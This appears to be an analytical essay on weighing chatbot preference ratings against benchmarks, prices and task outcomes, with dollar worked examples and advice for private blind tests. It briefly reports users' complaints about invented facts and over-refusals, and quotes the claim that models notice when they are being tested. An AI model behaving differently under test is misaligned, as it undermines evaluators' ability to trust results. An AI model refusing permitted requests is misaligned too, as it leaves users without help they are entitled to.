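The best argument for large training runs is that they pay off in work that Arena's chat voters rarely test. Anthropic, for example, does not have the top-rated chat model, but its Claude Fable 5.2 leads Arena's Coding Index by a wide margin. Williams names Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when discussing whether demand for the company's products can keep growing. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses now pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year each, up from 950 in September 2025. Chat ratings are unlikely to explain this growth, since Anthropic doesn't lead them. But the growth doesn't prove that better coding caused the sales, because Anthropic also hired, marketed and added capacity.

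A better model can also make the developer's own research cheaper. Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion on compute for research and development in the first half of 2026. If, for illustration, a new model helped its staff get the same results with 10% less compute, it would save about $450 million every six months, even if no customer used it. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would pay for itself in a little over a year. The benefit could be larger if the model also speeds up the work of researchers, whose time is scarce.

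Anthropic appears to be counting on AI to build better AI. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, this is the company's core plan, called "closing the loop", and the filing warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This strengthens the case for training more capable models but does little to justify spending on chat ratings, since an agent doesn't need a charming tone to find a better training method.

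The returns are still uncertain because developers have to commit to the spending before they know what their models will earn. Tully counts seven Anthropic contracts for computing capacity and equipment worth $630 billion, of which the company cannot cancel $441 billion, or 70%. Mowshowitz puts all its commitments at roughly $800 billion. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year. Paying the $441 billion evenly over ten years would take $44 billion a year, about two-thirds of that revenue. Paying it over five years would take $88 billion a year, which is more than the company's current revenue. Williams thinks Anthropic could pay easily if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation.

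## How to weigh preference ratings against other measures

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth on Arena's text leaderboard and first on its Coding Index. It cost almost five times as much for a typical task as the top-rated model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone choosing between the two has to decide which of these facts matter. The table compares the measures they could use.

| Measure | What it observes | Main blind spot | Cost to collect |
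|---|---|---|---|
| Preference rating | Which of two answers people like better | Errors that voters miss, and what an error costs | Free on a public leaderboard; a few minutes of reading per vote in a private test |
| Benchmark or capability index | Success on fixed tasks | Work unlike the tests, and training aimed at them | Free if published; from a fraction of a cent to over $50 per task to run |
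| Expert-judged work | Which piece of work a professional prefers | Flaws that appear only in use | Often an hour or more of a professional's time per comparison |
| Measured task outcome | Whether the job got done, and how long it took | Other kinds of work, and effects that take months to appear | Weeks of records and a fair comparison group |
| Price | What the buyer pays | Quality, review time and the cost of errors | Free, plus a trial run to find the cost per task |
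| Usage and revenue | What customers choose and pay for | Their reasons, which may include habit or brand | Low for the seller; outsiders get only fragments |

The cost of running a benchmark varies the most. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) sent 16,564 test prompts to eight models for a total of $5.35. On *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), where models have to prove that systems software is correct, Claude Opus 4.5 cost an average of $52 a task in one setting. It once cost more than $500 without finishing a proof.

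### Why a fixed weighted average is hard to defend

Preference ratings, benchmark scores and prices are on different scales, which distorts the simplest way to combine them, a weighted average with perhaps 30% for preference, 50% for benchmarks and 20% for price. Benchmarks also differ from one another. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that leading models score between 0.5 and 0.8 on GPQA, a science test, while scores on HumanEval, a programming test, run from 0.4 to 0.99. Averaging the raw scores would give HumanEval more influence just because its scores are more spread out, and would produce "a single number that means little".

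Dividing every score by its standard deviation puts the measures on a common scale, but the result then depends on which models are compared. Carbon's 25-point lead over Fable 5.2 is about 2.5 standard deviations among Arena's top fifteen models. If the standard deviation for the whole leaderboard is 100 points, the same lead is 0.25 standard deviations. Adding weaker models would shrink the gaps on other measures too, but by different amounts, so which of the two comes out ahead could change without any change in either model.

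Few models have results for every test, and *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) examines how missing results change the weight of the remaining ones. If the overall score is a plain average of published results, a developer could raise its model's score by not publishing the worst one.

The right weights also depend on the task. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted Arena votes from 2025 into 53 kinds of request and ranked the models separately for each. The rankings for applied engineering and home maintenance had correlations above 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the one for data processing and analysis had a correlation of only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. Small categories have noisier rankings, so part of the difference is chance, but the overall ranking would still have been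 a poor guide for a company that wanted to clean up spreadsheets.

A company could try to learn the weights from data, as Gutierrez and colleagues did when they adjusted benchmark questions to match preferences. They used results from about 1,000 models on 5,000 questions, with separate weights for helpfulness and honesty. Twenty well-chosen models could be enough, but the researchers chose their twenty using information that a company would not have in advance.

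### A decision rule in dollars

A buyer can avoid arbitrary weights by converting everything into money:

net value per task = s × V − u × H − R − C + S

Here s is the share of tasks the model does correctly, and V is the value of a correct result. u is the share of tasks with an uncaught error, and H is the harm from each such error. R is the cost of reviewing the result, and C is the model's price for the task. S is the value of the user's satisfaction with the answer, apart from its correctness. S is zero if a program copies the answer straight into a database.

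When we compare two models, we can estimate S for the preferred one as

S = (2w − 1) × v

where w is its win rate, 2w − 1 is the net gain in preferred answers, and v is what each of them is worth. Ideally w should come only from pairs in which both answers are correct, because voters partly reward accuracy and the rule has already counted that in s.

Most of this rule comes from Zellinger and Thomson's *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). They calculate a model's total cost from its price, the time users spend waiting, and its mistakes. They price each mistake at what the buyer would pay to avoid it. They object to choosing from a price–performance frontier because it can rule out bad models but doesn't show whether to choose a cheap model that makes more mistakes or an expensive one that makes fewer.

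Estimating the price of an error is the hard part. In their example of medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson take $500,000 as the average malpractice payout and estimate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a case, which prices an error at $333. They introduce this estimate as "about $1,000", so their own figures differ by a factor of three. The estimate also counts only payouts, not the harm to patients who never sue, so the full cost is probably much higher. But the buyer may not need an exact figure. Zellinger and Thomson suggest trying a range of error prices, because the same model is often best across most of it.

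Review time can matter more than the model's price. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the price of one attempt by the chance of success to get the expected cost of a correct answer. If a model costs 5 cents and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs 10 cents. A model that costs 24 cents and succeeds 60% of the time comes to 40 cents, so the cheaper one looks better. But someone has to check whether each attempt worked. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) adds that cost:

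cost of a success = (price + review cost) / success rate

If each review takes $10 of an expert's time, a success costs $20.10 with the cheap model and $17.07 with the expensive one.

### The top-rated model loses on contracts

Suppose a company is choosing a model to extract payment terms from supplier contracts. A top-rated model costs 5 cents a contract, and a rival rated 25 points lower costs 24 cents. The rating gap and typical task costs are Arena's figures for Carbon and Fable 5.2, but the other numbers are invented. The top-rated model gets 92% of contracts right and the rival gets 96%. Each correct result saves $6 of a clerk's time. A quick check takes 60 cents' worth of the clerk's time and catches half of the errors, and each error that gets through costs $80.

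| Per 100 contracts | Top-rated model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Value of correct results | $552 | $576 |
| Uncaught errors | −$320 | −$160 |
| Review | −$60 | −$60 |
| Model price | −$5 | −$24 |
| Net value | $167 | $332 |

Nobody reads these answers for pleasure, so S is zero and the 25-point lead is worth nothing. The rival would be the better choice even if uncaught errors cost nothing, because its four extra correct contracts save $24 and its higher price adds only $19. If each uncaught error costs $80, the rival would be worth its higher price even if it were only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the other model.

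### The top-rated model wins on speeches

Suppose a company sells personalized wedding speeches. It could use Carbon at 5 cents a speech or MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is rated 46 points lower, at about a cent. Either model can write a usable speech, and the customer reads it carefully before the wedding, so errors and review cost about the same with both. A speech the customer likes better is worth $2 to the company in fewer refunds and more recommendations.

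If the company's customers share the tastes of Arena's voters, Carbon's speeches will win about 57% of comparisons, a net gain of 13 per 100 speeches. That gain is worth $26, and Carbon costs $4 more. Carbon is the better choice as long as a preferred speech is worth at least 30 cents. For a free chatbot where a preferred answer is worth one cent, the gain would be 13 cents per 100 answers, so MiMo would be the better choice.

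### Choosing a chat assistant

Preference ratings are more useful to someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use than to most buyers, because that person's own satisfaction is what matters. The ratings are still a rough guide. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through technology forums. On a five-point scale, users gave Claude an average of 3.80, ChatGPT and DeepSeek 3.78, and Gemini 3.51. The differences among the four were not statistically significant, but there is no sign that Gemini's users were happier, even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place on Arena at about that time.

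People were rating whole products. ChatGPT's users said its interface was their most important reason for choosing it, while DeepSeek's users said personal recommendations were. The most common complaint was invented facts (38 of 170 responses), followed by refusals and other content restrictions (26).

Finding your own favorite model may also bring only a small gain. In the routing simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, giving each user the single model that suited them best beat giving everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro 55% of the time. The win rate was 53% when the system had to learn each user's tastes from 40 votes. For someone who asks 100 questions a month, that is six to ten more preferred answers.

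A sensible approach is to choose two or three highly rated assistants with acceptable prices and features, use them for a week, and check some of their answers on a subject you know well. There is little need to commit to one. Among the active users who gave complete answers to Awan and colleagues, 82% used at least two.

### Choosing a model for a workflow

For a company choosing a model, the best evidence is how often each model completes the company's own tasks and how much review the results need. Benchmarks and category rankings can narrow the list to a few candidates. Expert graders are useful when the work has no single right answer, as with a marketing plan. A preference rating adds useful evidence if customers will read the output, or if employees would avoid a model they find irritating.

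A company that chooses a model only by price or only by accuracy can choose badly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the cost of completing a puzzle with more than a million moves, using repeated votes among a model's answers to correct mistakes. Of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest token price and o3-mini made the fewest errors per move. GPT-4.1 mini was best on neither measure but had by far the lowest expected cost.

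Zellinger and Thomson argue that companies automating meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model, since errors cost far more than tokens. On difficult mathematics questions, they found that reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. If waiting cost $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10.

That is good advice for the contracts if "most powerful" means most reliable at the task. Many models may be equally reliable at simple work. Erol and colleagues found that a correct answer to a two-digit addition problem cost about 400 times as much with OpenAI's o1 as with the small Llama 3.1 8B. On competition mathematics, the average cost per problem was $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with the Llama model, assuming a human expert took over when that was cheaper.

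### Judging a training run

Developers face a harder version of the same choice because they have to pick a target before they train. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Investors have a similar problem. According to Willison, by April 2025 people were using Arena's scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

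A capability index and tests of long tasks show whether the run improved the model. To find out whether the run was profitable, the developer needs to know how much extra profit the new model brings in. Comparing revenue before and after the launch isn't enough, because a growing company would have earned more anyway.

A better test is to give the new model to a random half of users and keep the old one for the rest. Suppose 5.3% of people with the new model subscribe at $20 a month, compared with 5.0% of the others. Across 100 million users, that is 300,000 more subscribers and $72 million a year. That alone would not repay a $1 billion training run, but the developer should also count sales to businesses, savings in its own research and the customers it would have lost to rivals if it had kept the old model.

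A preference rating is useful to an investor mainly because it is available early. Votes can show within days that people dislike a new model's tone, long before cancellations appear in the accounts. The investor should check that the rated version is the one on sale and ask how many versions the developer tested. The rating should get little weight if most revenue comes from coding or other work that Arena's chat voters rarely test.

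### Running a private blind comparison

A company or individual can measure preference and correctness on their own prompts. A private test of two models could work like this:

1. Pick about 200 recent requests at random, rather than favorites or trick questions, and remove confidential details. Leave out greetings. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 Arena prompts that were just greetings, and voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles although the answers were often nearly identical.
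2. Get one answer per prompt from each model, with the settings and instructions you would use in practice. Record the version, price and time taken.
3. Hide the models' names and randomly choose which answer goes on the left. As Chen and colleagues note, blind voters can't judge a model by its reputation.
4. Ask people who know the work to vote, with options for a tie and for two bad answers, and to give a short reason. *DSArena* (2026), which compares models on data analysis, collects reasons alongside blind votes and separately records whether the analysis ran.
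5. Note each answer's length and formatting. If your product will remove the formatting, remove it before the vote. A few hundred votes are too few for a precise style correction, but you can still see whether one model wins only when its answer is longer.
6. Have someone who hasn't seen the votes check correctness, by running the code, opening the sources or comparing the result with a known answer.

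One reason to hide models' names from raters is that habit can affect ratings. In Awan and colleagues' survey, people who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had tried another assistant first rated it 2.82. The researchers suspect that people become attached to their first tool. Some people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may also have already stopped using it. Either way, users' opinions of a familiar product are hard to separate from their history with it.

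Checking correctness separately from preference matters even when a question has a clear right answer. Jung and colleagues had two language models mark Arena answers to 2,143 mathematics questions, and kept only cases where the two models agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Both answers were right in 67% of cases, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those. Votes on mathematics answers therefore often reflect how well the answers explain the solution.

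With 200 decisive votes, you would probably detect a preference of 60% to 40%, but not one of 55% to 45%. It is better to fix the number of votes in advance, because stopping as soon as one model is ahead makes a chance lead look real. If neither model is clearly preferred or more accurate, the cheaper one is the better choice. Measuring rare errors takes a larger test. Even if a model makes no serious mistakes in 200 answers, its true error rate could be as high as 1.5%. If each mistake costs $80, that rate would add an average of $1.20 per task, far more than the price difference between most models.

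### Whether preference votes should guide evaluation

Defenders of preference votes, including Arena's founders in *Chatbot Arena*, argue that fixed tests cover too little and go out of date. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), an interview with the founders on the website of one of their investors, makes the case for fresh and subjective data. Arena also argued in its October 2026 funding announcement, quoted by IT之家, that fixed benchmarks stop working once models notice they are being tested.

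Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* found that, in 355,575 battles from 2024, about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from earlier days and fewer than 1% appeared in popular benchmarks. A developer therefore can't do well on Arena by memorizing benchmark answers. But fresh prompts do little to stop a developer from tuning a model's style to voters' tastes, which change much more slowly than their questions.

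Surge AI makes the bluntest case for dropping the votes. It says voters skim for two seconds, don't check facts, and reward length, bold type and emoji. As a result, it argues, developers who try to climb the ranking end up with models that look competent but make things up. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

That figure probably overstates how often voters choose the wrong answer. If every vote had been a choice between two answers, random voting would have produced 50% disagreement, so Arena's voters would have done slightly worse than chance. Jung and colleagues' mathematics results, and Fradkin and colleagues' finding that the more accurate answer usually wins, suggest that voters do better than that. Many of the 500 votes were probably close calls or ties, where careful people could disagree too. Surge AI sells an alternative, but it is right that unpaid strangers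 have little reason to check an answer.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than "performance in sustained, consequential, multi-turn tasks". Its evidence is mostly *The Leaderboard Illusion*'s findings about private testing and unequal access to data. Those findings show that developers can tune models for Arena, but not that users vote for the most persuasive answers. The claim that leaderboards don't measure sustained performance is stronger, since a vote on a short chat is weak evidence of how well a model would do a week of work.

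Jung and colleagues also worry that a single rating merges conflicting values, so a model could rise because it agrees with whoever votes most, even if those voters are careful. More votes from the same people would not fix this. On political and historical disputes, they found 81 decisive battles in which at least one answer took a side. Answers that took a side won 54% of the time and those that presented several views won 46%, a difference that could easily be chance.

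Some of Arena's best-known critics don't want to abolish it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues say that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if it is "done right". Jung and colleagues would keep the votes but let people choose which kinds of prompt count. They built a tool for this and tried it with ten practitioners.

This reformist position is the most convincing. There is a strong case against using votes as evidence of accuracy or of performance on long tasks, where better measures exist. But for finding out whether people like an answer, no measure is better than asking them. Researchers also need fresh votes to check their LLM judges.
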